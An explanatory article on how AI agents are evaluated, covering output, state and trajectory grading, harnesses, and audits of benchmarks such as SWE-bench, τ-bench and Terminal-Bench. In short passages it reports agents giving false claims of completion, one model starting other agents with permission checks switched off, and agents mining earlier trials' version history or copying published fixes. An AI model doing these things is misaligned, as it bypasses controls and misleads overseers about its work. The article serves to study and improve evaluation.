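# How AI Agents Are Evaluated: Final Outputs, Environment State, Trajectories, Harnesses and Infrastructure

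## What an agent evaluation consists of

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for example by searching files, running programs, sending messages or changing database records. In an agent evaluation, an evaluator gives the agent a problem, lets it work, and scores some part of what happened. Product teams use the scores to find out whether an update has made their agent worse. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark scores also shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. A score depends on which part of the agent's work the evaluator examined and on the software and machines around the model. Evaluators disagree about what to examine and how much of the score to attribute to the model.

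### From a single answer to a loop

The older kind of test for a language model consists of questions with one correct answer each. In MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the model picks an option and a program compares it with the answer key. In notation, answer = model(question). *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in such a test the input never changes, the grader looks at the output once, and nothing in the environment responds to what the model does.

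Agents need more machinery, because a model alone cannot do anything except produce text. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, describe the bare model as having no memory across calls and no ability to act. It can write a request to look up an order, but some other program has to carry out the request and feed the answer back. That program is the agent harness (many writers say "scaffold"), and it runs the model in a loop. One pass through the loop has five steps:

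```
o = observe(s)       read what the environment shows
c = build(h, o)      assemble the context for the model
a = model(c)         generate the next action
s = act(s, a)        run the action, which may change the environment
h = h + (o, a)       add the step to the history, then repeat
```

The environment state s consists of the files, databases and services at that moment. The history h starts with the instructions and grows with every step. The context c is the text the model receives on this pass, which may be much shorter than the history. The action a is usually a tool call, which is a structured request to run a particular function, but it can also be a message to a person. The loop ends when the agent submits its work or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. According to Kirgis and colleagues, loops range from a handful of model calls to thousands of steps.

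*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) writes the loop more compactly, with one state that contains the history, the files, the plan and the remaining budget. Keeping s and h separate makes it easier to see what can be graded. When the loop stops, an evaluator can grade the last action, the environment as the agent left it, or the whole history, whereas a question-and-answer test leaves only an answer. Mistakes can also affect later steps, because a wrong action changes both s and h, and every later action depends on them.

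### One refund, three verdicts

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide Anthropic published in January 2026, gives an example task in which a support agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. The checks include whether the agent called an identity-verification tool, whether the refund was at most $100 and whether the ticket was marked as resolved. A version of this task can illustrate what different graders can detect. The agent must check the customer's identity and then refund an order if it cost no more than $100. The order cost $80.

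Suppose that in one attempt the agent reads the ticket, looks up the order and calls the refund tool. The tool returns a timeout error, although the payment has gone through. The agent calls the tool again, receives a confirmation, marks the ticket as resolved and tells the customer that it has refunded the $80. It never checks who the customer is. The database now holds two $80 refunds for one order and no record of an identity check.

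A grader that reads only the closing message passes this attempt because the message politely states the right order and amount. A grader that adds up the refunds in the database fails it because they total $160 instead of $80. A grader that goes through the tool calls also fails it, because the agent paid out money without checking identity. The two failures are independent. If the refund tool had worked the first time, the customer would have received exactly $80, but the agent would still have skipped the identity check. An agent that did check identity could still have paid twice after the same timeout.

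The exact wording of a check also matters. The state check in Anthropic's illustration requires a refund with the status "processed" and a ticket with the status "resolved", and the database with two refunds could satisfy both. The $100 limit on each refund call would not catch the error either, because each call was for $80. To find the double payment, the evaluator has to count the refunds or add them up.

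Errors of this size do occur. Kirgis and colleagues list refunds and charges wrong by more than double the correct amount among the costly actions that researchers have found in agent logs. For this reason, some benchmarks ignore the agent's own account. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) describes one such benchmark, τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. In its retail and airline tests, a hidden check determines whether the agent completed the task.

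### The vocabulary

A task is one test problem: a starting environment, instructions and criteria for success. In the refund case, these are the shop's database with the order in it, the customer's ticket, and the rules about identity and amount. Harbor, an agent-testing framework from the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, stores each task as a directory of files. Harbor's *Task Structure* lists an instruction, a definition of the environment, a test script and an optional reference solution, which the task's author can use to confirm that the task is solvable. Other frameworks use the same words for different things. Meridian Labs' *Task Format* explains that a Harbor task corresponds to a "sample" in the evaluation framework Inspect, and that an Inspect "task" is a collection of problems, which Harbor calls a dataset.

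A trial is one attempt by an agent at a task. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so evaluators usually run several trials per task. They then report figures such as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

The trajectory is the full record of a trial: messages, recorded reasoning, tool calls and what the tools returned. It is also called a transcript, trace or log. Evaluators have to log it separately from the model's context, because a harness may summarise or drop old steps to make room, so the final context can lack most of what happened.

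The final output is what the agent delivers at the end, such as an answer, a report, a code patch or, in the refund case, the message to the customer. The environment state includes unrequested side effects, like the second refund. The final output and the final environment state together make up the result of a trial, regardless of the steps the agent took.

"Outcome" is the word most likely to mislead a reader who moves between papers. Anthropic uses it for the final environment state. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the word the same way. Kirgis and colleagues use it for the pass or fail verdict, and Wang and colleagues use it for a task's score between 0 and 1. "Outcome-based evaluation" can therefore mean either inspecting the database or running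 any test that reports a verdict and ignores the trajectory, even if the test never checks the database.

"Harness" has a similar problem, since it names two separate pieces of software. The agent harness turns a model into an agent by building its context, running its tool calls and applying the rules for retrying and stopping. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, is an example. The evaluation harness, which sits outside the agent, sets up the tasks, starts and records the trials, applies the graders and adds up the results. "Scaffold" and "agent harness" do not always mean the same thing either. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) uses "scaffolding" for the instructions and tool descriptions given to the model and "harness" for the program that runs the loop, but says that many of these terms have no agreed definition.

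A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent can load for a particular kind of task. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes skills as instruction files in Markdown, a simple text format, and Harbor treats any directory containing a SKILL.md file as a skill. A tool performs a single action, such as issuing a refund. A skill for refunds would list the steps around that action: verify the customer, read the policy, and, after an error, check whether the payment went through before trying again.

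### Who or what does the grading

A grader is the code, model or person that scores some part of a trial. A code grader is a program that applies a fixed check, such as adding up the refunds on an order. It is fast and repeatable but can reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee. An LLM judge is a language model that scores the work against written criteria, such as whether the reply showed empathy for the customer, but it can score the same work differently on different runs. A human grader applies expert judgement but is slow and expensive, so evaluators often use people to check the LLM judges and automate most of the grading.

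The choice of grader is separate from the choice of what to grade. Code can check a database or search a trajectory for the identity-verification call, and an LLM judge can read a closing message or a thousand steps of log. One task can also have several graders, which requires a rule for combining their results. Anthropic describes a binary rule, under which every grader must pass; a weighted rule, under which the combined score must reach a threshold; and mixtures of the two. The refund trial fails under the binary rule but could pass under a weighted rule that gives most of the points for message quality.

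### Five layers

The refund trial raises five questions, and each belongs to a different layer of the evaluation.

| Layer | Question | In the refund trial |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Is what the agent handed over right? | The message states the correct order and amount |
| State | What did the agent change, including things nobody asked for? | The customer received $160 for an $80 order |
| Path | How did the agent get there, and did it break a rule on the way? | It never checked identity, and it repeated a payment without looking up the first |
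| Model, harness and skills | Which part of the agent earned or lost the score? | A harness that refuses refund calls before an identity check could have stopped the same model |
| Infrastructure | How far did machines, limits and chance move the score? | A faster payment server would have returned no timeout, and probably one refund |

An evaluator can grade the output, the state and the path. How the agent is divided into parts and what infrastructure it runs on help explain where a score came from, whichever of the three was graded. Published frameworks make some of these distinctions. In *AgentAtlas* (2026), evaluators assess separately whether the result is correct, whether the trajectory is sound, and whether the agent chose correctly between acting, asking, refusing, stopping, confirming and recovering. The refund agent, for example, acted again after the timeout when it should have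 confirmed. *AgentCompass* (2026) is evaluation software that keeps the benchmark, the harness and the environment in separate modules, so that a tester can replace one without changing the others.

### Where the borders run

Output and state are easy to confuse, because an agent's output is often a file and files are part of the state. They differ in how the evidence reaches the grader. SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues in Python projects, asks for a patch (a list of changes to the code) and grades it as a final output. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* explains that the harness prepares a container (an isolated set of files and programs that behaves like a small separate computer), applies the patch to the code there and runs the project's tests. Anything else the agent did in its own workspace, such as installing stray packages or wrecking a database, doesn't affect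 the tests.

By default, Harbor inspects the environment's state instead. Its test script runs inside the container the agent has just used, with access to the working directory, any tools the agent installed and any program still running. In May 2026 Harbor (2026) added the option of running the tests in a separate sandbox that receives only copied files, which can change a task from one graded on state to one graded on output. For a task such as "start a web server on this machine", a test in the agent's own container can send the server a request. A test in the separate sandbox can at most read the files the agent wrote, because running processes are lost in the transfer.

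A file can also record the environment's state. Harbor lets a task author specify a command to run after the agent has finished. The command writes the contents of a neighbouring database to a file, which Harbor then passes to the tests. Such a copy of the shop's database would contain both refunds. It counts as evidence about the state because the task author chose what to copy, regardless of what the agent reported.

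Whether a state grader can detect a skipped step depends on what the environment records. For example, if a shop logs every identity check in its database, a state grader can detect that one is missing. Otherwise, the omission shows up only in the trajectory.

Evaluators have to draw the remaining boundary, between the agent and the infrastructure, by convention. Wang and colleagues, who compare harnesses on medical tasks, count prompts, tool formats, retry rules and stopping rules as parts of the harness. They keep the model version, serving software, context window size and time limit the same for every harness. By that convention, if a slow server makes a refund call fail and the harness automatically repeats the call, the retry is a flaw in the harness and the slow server is part of the infrastructure. Real systems are sometimes hard to separate this way. Kirgis and colleagues note that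 benchmarks often ship with their own scaffolding, and that model providers build tool calling into some of their developer interfaces.

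## Grading the final output

The simplest way to evaluate an agent is to score its final output and ignore how it got there. In a January 2026 guide, Anthropic's engineers advise that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". They found that the common instinct to check for particular tool calls in a particular order leads to tests that are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designer did not anticipate.

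In an example elsewhere in the guide, an agent has to fix a login bug involving empty passwords, and one grader checks its path by requiring calls to tools named read_file, edit_file and run_tests. An agent that made the same fix with a shell command would fail that check even if its patch were perfect. Anthropic includes the check only to show the range of possible graders, and says that in practice coding evaluations typically rely on unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of code) and an LLM judge for code quality.

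Grading the output is also cheap and repeatable. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, explains in *Research Update* (2025) that evaluators can reuse the same tests on every new system, that the tests run quickly, and that nobody has to review the work by hand. Evaluators can also compare very different agents, since the same tests can score a patch from a simple loop or from a team of models. Finally, the person who asked for the work usually receives only the deliverable.

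With output grading, the test's author no longer has to anticipate every acceptable route, but still has to anticipate every acceptable result. For example, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. According to Anthropic, its solution was better for the customer than the benchmark's expected solution.

### Matching an answer

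Questions with short, definite answers are the easiest to grade. GAIA, a benchmark of 466 tasks for general assistants, uses questions of this kind. The agent may have to browse the web, read files and reason over many steps, but a program can grade its final answer by comparing it with a reference. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three harnesses and graded 5,907 completed attempts with GAIA's official scorer, without an LLM judge. One harness divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, but the scorer checked only the final answer.

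A program can compare an answer a with a reference r in several ways:

```
exact         pass if a = r
normalised    pass if N(a) = N(r)
tolerant      pass if |a - r| <= e
```

N is a function that removes formatting differences, and e is the largest numerical error the evaluator will accept. If the reference is a number, GAIA's scorer normalises the agent's answer by stripping currency signs, percent signs and commas, so "$1,250" matches 1250. For ordinary text it ignores capitalisation, spaces and punctuation, and it compares lists item by item. Numbers must still be equal after normalisation, so an answer rounded differently from the reference fails.

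CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then discovered that the grader rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, which rounds to 96.12. Other tasks had ambiguous instructions, or involved randomness that made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed the faults and switched to a less constrained harness, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic does not report the effect of each change separately, so the 53-point increase does not measure grading error alone.

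A mismatch between the instructions and the grader can also distort scores. METR found that the instructions for several tasks in one of its benchmarks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. Anthropic's guide reports that Claude models lost points for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

Fixed grading rules work poorly when a correct answer can take many forms. In CritPt, a set of 71 theoretical physics problems, the answer may be a formula, and two formulas can look different and still be equal. For its September 2026 system card (the report a developer publishes alongside a model) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to compare the solutions with the reference answers. Experts first corrected 31 of the problem statements, which were ambiguous or incomplete or contained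 typos.

### Running tests on a patch

Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so comparing a patch with a reference text would reject correct patches. SWE-bench runs tests on the patched code instead. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses in detail an example from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics.

SymPy's function nthroot_mod(a, n, p) should return every x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it misses x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For a = 17 × 17, n = 5 and p = 17, zero is a solution, because 17 divides both 0⁵ and 289, but the function did not return it. The agent receives this report and the code as it stood before the repair. It does not see the tests, which fall into two groups:

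- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once someone has fixed the issue. For the reported bug, such a test would call the function with a multiple of p and check that 0 is among the roots.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the human repair. They catch patches that fix the bug but break something that used to work.

The agent solves the item only if every test in both groups passes. A patch that added 0 to every list of roots would pass the test for the missing zero but fail any older test in which 0 is not a root.

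The tests come from the pull request (PR) in which developers originally submitted their repair for review. They wrote the tests to check their own change. The SymPy PR fixed three issues, but the problem description covers only the one about the missing zero. OpenAI found that models often repair the described fault correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues. It calls such tests "wide".

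An item from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the opposite fault, a "narrow" test. The issue is a request to show Python's type hints in certain diagrams. The developers wrote a helper function called get_annotation, and the tests import it by name. That name isn't in the issue, so a working solution with a differently named helper crashes the tests before they can check anything.

### The audits of SWE-bench

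OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove items like these. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138: narrow tests in 35.5%, wide tests in 18.8%, and miscellaneous faults in the remaining 5.1%.

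Those percentages describe the items a strong model found hard, which are more likely to have faulty tests. The 59.4% of 138 comes to 82 problems, which is about 16% of the full set even if the other 362 are all sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a smaller share of items is flawed, between 5% and 10%.

If nobody could pass those 82 items, scores would stop at about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, but by September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% on the leaderboard in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the faulty items must therefore be passable. A capable model may be able to guess what the hidden tests require, or it may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI found evidence of prior exposure in its own model GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one task, the tests required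 a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. The model's recorded reasoning includes a statement that Django, the web framework involved, added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 probe three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised material. All three reproduced the original repair or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same.

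Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for a few more months. A table that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' documents lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% in June. Anthropic's September system card reports three other SWE-bench variants (Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal) but not Verified. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) includes SWE-bench Pro and another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, in its July results. Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models because scores have saturated.

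SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement, has similar problems. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used an automated filter to flag 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Some of the faults inflate scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

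Writing new tasks avoids memorised answers, but the tests can still be too narrow. DeepSWE has 113 tasks written from scratch, often with hidden tests that fit a single reference solution. Anthropic reports that some of Claude Fable 5.1's failures on DeepSWE were valid solutions, for example ones that checked their inputs more strictly than the reference did. Anthropic has an interest in explaining the failures this way, but OpenAI found the same fault in both SWE-bench sets.

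ProgramBench avoids the problem of internal names by testing only behaviour. The agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and has to rebuild the source code. More than 247,000 tests check whether the new program behaves like the original. Anthropic still excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9 on its own tests.

### Test-passing code and mergeable code

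Even sound tests leave out much of what makes a patch usable. In an August 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). Researchers reviewed 15 of the patches by hand and judged none ready to merge. Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, so the sample of passing patches is tiny. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or incorrect documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a test-passing patch, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers needed for the whole job.

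The reviewers in that study did not maintain the projects in question. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) put this right by recruiting four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had in fact merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to correct for the strictness and inconsistency of human review:

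adjusted rate = share the maintainers accept / 0.68

Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. If they would accept a model's patches for 34% of the issues, its adjusted rate is 50%. The models' adjusted rates were on average 24 points lower than their SWE-bench scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

Maintainers rejected some patches for verbose code or for not following a project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. They rejected other patches that had passed the tests because they did not resolve the issue or broke other code. The maintainers found all of these problems in the patches themselves, so the merge studies are better evidence for examining more of the output than for grading the trajectory.

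METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their patches after a review, and METR expects better prompting to remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, several generations behind the current ones. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) covers newer models and reports two scores on the same tasks: a basic solve rate, which leaves out design preferences, and a "tasteful" rate, which adds the score of a "taste judge" and design criteria specific to each task.

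| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Tasteful as a share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest basic rate of the four models and the lowest tasteful rate. Which model ranks first therefore depends on how much of the patch the evaluator grades, and on whether the taste judge's preferences match those of working engineers.

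### Rubrics and pairwise comparison

A rubric is a list of criteria that a grader marks one by one. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, combines a rubric with tests. In outline, such a score has the form

score = B × (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

where B is 1 if the patch meets every compulsory requirement and 0 otherwise, each c is the mark on one criterion and each w is its weight. The compulsory requirements in FrontierCode are mainly hidden tests, and LLM judges mark some of the other criteria, such as whether the patch includes the tests it should.

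FrontierCode also fails any patch that changes a file outside the task's scope, even if the change is correct or helpful. According to Anthropic, this rule lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score at higher reasoning effort. The model's pass rate on correctness kept rising with effort, but it also made more small unrequested changes, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file, so its overall score peaked at medium effort. A team that has to review every changed line might well want this rule, while another might welcome the comment, so a rubric score reflects its author's preferences as well as the quality of the work.

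Reports and other professional documents usually can't be graded by running tests, so grading relies more on a rubric. For research reports, Anthropic suggests checking whether the retrieved sources support the claims, whether the report contains the key facts a good answer needs, and whether its sources are authoritative. It advises using a separate LLM judge for each dimension and letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information to decide. It also favours partial credit, since a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately.

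Pairwise comparison avoids absolute marks. The judge sees two outputs for the same task and picks the better one. Judges can favour whichever output they read first, so a careful evaluator shows each pair in both orders. After many comparisons, a rating system such as Elo, which comes from chess, turns the wins and losses into one number per agent. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

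P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. GDPval-AA, a benchmark of professional tasks, produces ratings of this kind. In Anthropic's September table, Claude Fable 5.1 has 1853 on its second version and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has 1711. On the usual scale, a lead of 142 points means winning about 69% of comparisons. It does not tell a buyer whether either agent's work is good enough to use, because the better of two poor reports still wins.

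### Calibrating a judge against experts

Anthropic recommends calibrating LLM judges closely against human experts. The experts and the judge independently grade the same sample of outputs. The evaluator then reviews the cases where they disagree, rewrites the vague criteria, and repeats the comparison on a new sample to check that the new rubric improves agreement beyond the original cases.

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. Suppose experts pass 80 of 100 reports, the judge also passes 80, and they agree on 76. That looks respectable, but two graders who each passed 80% at random would agree on 68% of reports (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

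κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge passes 12 of the 20 reports that the experts failed.

Calibrating a judge against experts' grades can't make it more reliable than those grades. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged, although they rated the average patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable. Anthropic likewise warns that experts may disagree about whether a research report is comprehensive. With only one expert's grades, an evaluator can't tell a judge's error from a difference of taste, so two experts need to grade at least part of the sample.

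### What the final output leaves out

An agent's closing message can be false, and a judge that reads only the message cannot detect the error. Coding tasks are less affected, because the grader can run the tests itself instead of trusting the agent's claim that they pass. Anthropic checks for false claims of completion in a separate audit of its models' behaviour, and found them less often in Mythos 5.1 than in earlier models.

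A grader that receives only the deliverable also misses side effects. METR's researchers deleted leftover debugging files from the patches before the maintainers saw them, since nobody had told the agents to clean up. That was fair to the agents, but it meant that the maintainers did not judge those files. More serious actions can leave no trace in the deliverable. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model started other agents with permission checks switched off to finish a user's task.

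An agent can also find an answer instead of working it out. Anthropic noticed that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by looking through the version history left over from earlier trials. In METR's 2025 study, agents sometimes copied the human developers' solution from GitHub. METR identified those runs by checking their records and excluded them. Passing the tests doesn't show whether an agent copied its patch, because a copied patch can be identical to one worked out from the issue.

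## Grading the state the agent leaves behind

An agent's closing message can be false, so some evaluators check the state of the environment after the agent finishes, such as whether a reservation exists, a card is frozen or a web server responds. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces the current version of a widely used customer-service benchmark, in which success depends on the right database updates, not on "how polished or convincing the conversation sounds".

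Like output grading, state grading lets the agent choose how to do the task, but it can also catch side effects that don't appear in the final output.

### Required and forbidden changes

A state check is a predicate (a test with a yes-or-no answer) on two states: the environment before the agent started, s₀, and after it stopped, s₁. It has two parts. The required changes must be present and the forbidden ones absent:

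```
D = difference(s₀, s₁)     every record added, altered or deleted
pass if   required ⊆ D   and   D ⊆ allowed
```

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". For the refund task, the required changes are one $80 refund on the order and a ticket marked as resolved. The allowed changes are those two plus anything harmless, such as a new line in an access log. In the trial with the double payment, D contains both required changes, so the trial would pass a check that used only the first condition. It fails the full check because the second refund is not an allowed change.

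The grader needs the starting state as well as the final one. If an order already had a refund from last week, a test for "a refund exists" would pass an agent that did nothing. The grader also has to compare the two states to detect deletions.

Evaluators have to judge how long to make the allowed list. If it contains only the required changes, the final database must exactly match one goal database. A longer list lets the agent do the task in more ways, but the evaluator has to anticipate every harmless change. Some benchmarks don't forbid any changes. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500, and the score is the final bank balance, which doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Claude Opus 4.5 finished with $4,967.06, according to Anthropic.

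### Comparing the final database with a goal

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, June 2024) is the best-known design of the strict kind. It simulates a shop and an airline, each with a database, a set of tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer. When the customer ends the conversation, a program compares the database with the goal state.

In one of the 115 retail tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. The customer's hidden instructions cover this case: if only one is possible, choose whichever saves more money, and ask how much each would save. A successful agent therefore returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The score is

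r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required figures. Both are otherwise 0. The program only looks for the figures as strings of characters, so it would not notice if the agent attached them to the wrong options.

Exact comparison works here because the tools are deterministic, so the same changes to the same starting data always produce the same database. The customer's instructions must also lead to a single outcome. If they don't name a payment card, the simulated customer may pick a different one in each trial, and an agent that makes no mistakes will sometimes fail. To find such gaps, Yao, Shinn and colleagues ran an agent on each draft task, read the trajectory and made the instructions more specific. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those with low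 success rates.

When the policy forbids the request in a task, the goal database is the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes the comparison.

Later versions keep the principle but change what the agent has to do. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must talk the customer through a repair. A generator assembles the telecom tasks from small actions such as turning on mobile data, and Sierra says every completed task leaves a measurable change in the simulated environment. The current version, τ³-Bench, which Barres dates to March 18, 2026, adds banking and voice calls and corrects many of the older tasks. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) packages 375 tasks from the airline, retail, telecom and banking domains.

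In the banking tasks of *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek et al., 2026), the goal state can differ from what the customer asks for. The agent has 698 documents to search for policies and the names of some tools. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card, but the card's policy and the transaction history require the agent to cancel it, so freezing it fails the check. In March 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, passed about 25.5% of the banking trials. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania et al., 2026) has one agent build the customer-service agent, which then faces simulated customers. Agents built by Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code passed 23.9% of those simulations, compared with 82.2% for a reference solution by experts.

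*SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for concentrating on changes to the environment. It separates the steps in which agents altered the environment from those in which they only read it. On τ-bench's airline tasks, each additional deviation in a state-changing step cut the odds of success by up to 92%, which would lower a 50% chance of success to about 7%. This result follows partly from how τ-bench defines success, though. The benchmark grades the final database, so a mistaken lookup does no harm unless it leads to a mistaken change or message.

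### Simulated customers

The model that plays the customer in τ-bench sees its instructions and the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. It words its requests differently each time, which tests whether the agent can reach the same final database through different conversations. However, if the simulated customer forgets a detail or agrees to the wrong thing, the final database also changes, and the benchmark counts the mistake against the agent.

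Newer versions give the simulated customer less freedom. Barres and Dong tie the customer's behaviour to its tools and to what it can observe. Shi, Zytek and colleagues write conditional rules for key moments and let the model improvise the rest. In one case, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the customer reveals that one has turned up in a jacket pocket.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that simulated customers are unreliable proxies for human users, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measures how the two differ on the 165 original τ-bench tasks.

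Failures that the agent didn't cause can lower its score substantially. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) translated and adapted the benchmark for Japan and used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort failed trials by cause. GLM-5.2 failed 63 of 342 retail trials. GPT-5.6 Sol attributed 23 of those failures to the agent, 36 to the simulated customer and 4 to the evaluation software. Excluding the 40 failures not attributed to the agent would raise its pass rate from 82% to 92%. Yano and colleagues suspect that the simulated customer follows its guidelines less faithfully in Japanese, so it may cause a smaller share of failures in English.

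### Checking apps, pages, files and machines

AppWorld (2024) has 750 tasks in a simulated world of everyday apps, which the agent operates by writing code. Its tests fail an agent that makes collateral changes or misses required ones, so they correspond to the full predicate with an allowed list. For example, an agent asked to pay back one friend should fail if it does so but also deletes an unrelated message. Building such a benchmark takes a lot of work. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) cites about 60,000 lines of code for AppWorld's engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and 1,800 unit tests, over 14 months.

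WebArena (2023) runs its own copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. For tasks that only involve finding a page, the grader checks the address and content of the agent's final page. For tasks that change data, it also checks the site's backend. As Anthropic explains, this confirms that the agent placed an order, "not just that the confirmation page appeared". The grader also uses a language model as a judge to match some free-text answers. Anthropic replaced the original GPT-4 judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the judge's prompt when it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 65.3%. Two scores from WebArena's "official" grader may therefore come from different judges.

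OSWorld (2024) extends the approach to a whole desktop computer. No single database holds the state of a desktop, so each task has a script that inspects the relevant files, application settings, database contents or interface elements. The script covers only what its author thought to inspect, so an agent that correctly edits a spreadsheet but also deletes the folder beside it will pass unless the script checks for the folder. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) also classes OSWorld's environments as not fully controlled, meaning that their starting states are not reproducible or depend on outside services that can change. OSWorld's maintainers released a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025.

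In Terminal-Bench, the agent works at a command line on tasks such as compiling a Linux kernel. Epoch AI takes its results from the leaderboard for version 2.0, which has 89 tasks. As in Harbor's default setup, the tests run in the agent's container, so they can use programs the agent built or left running. But if the agent replaced a program that the test script calls, deliberately or not, the result may be unreliable.

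State tests can be too narrow in the same way as patch tests. In an audit of Terminal-Bench, Anthropic describes tasks that ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location.

### Partial credit behind a safety gate

Instead of a single pass or fail, Harness-Bench awards partial credit for each part of the work. Its October 2026 revision has 300 tasks, divided into 1,408 modules such as "the records are updated" or "the report agrees with the data". The score for a task is

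Q = g × (w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ)

where each x is 1 if the module passes all its checks and 0 otherwise, and the weights w add up to 1. The gate g is 1 if the agent stayed within the safety rules. It is 0 if the agent tampered with a protected resource, disclosed sensitive data or took a prohibited action.

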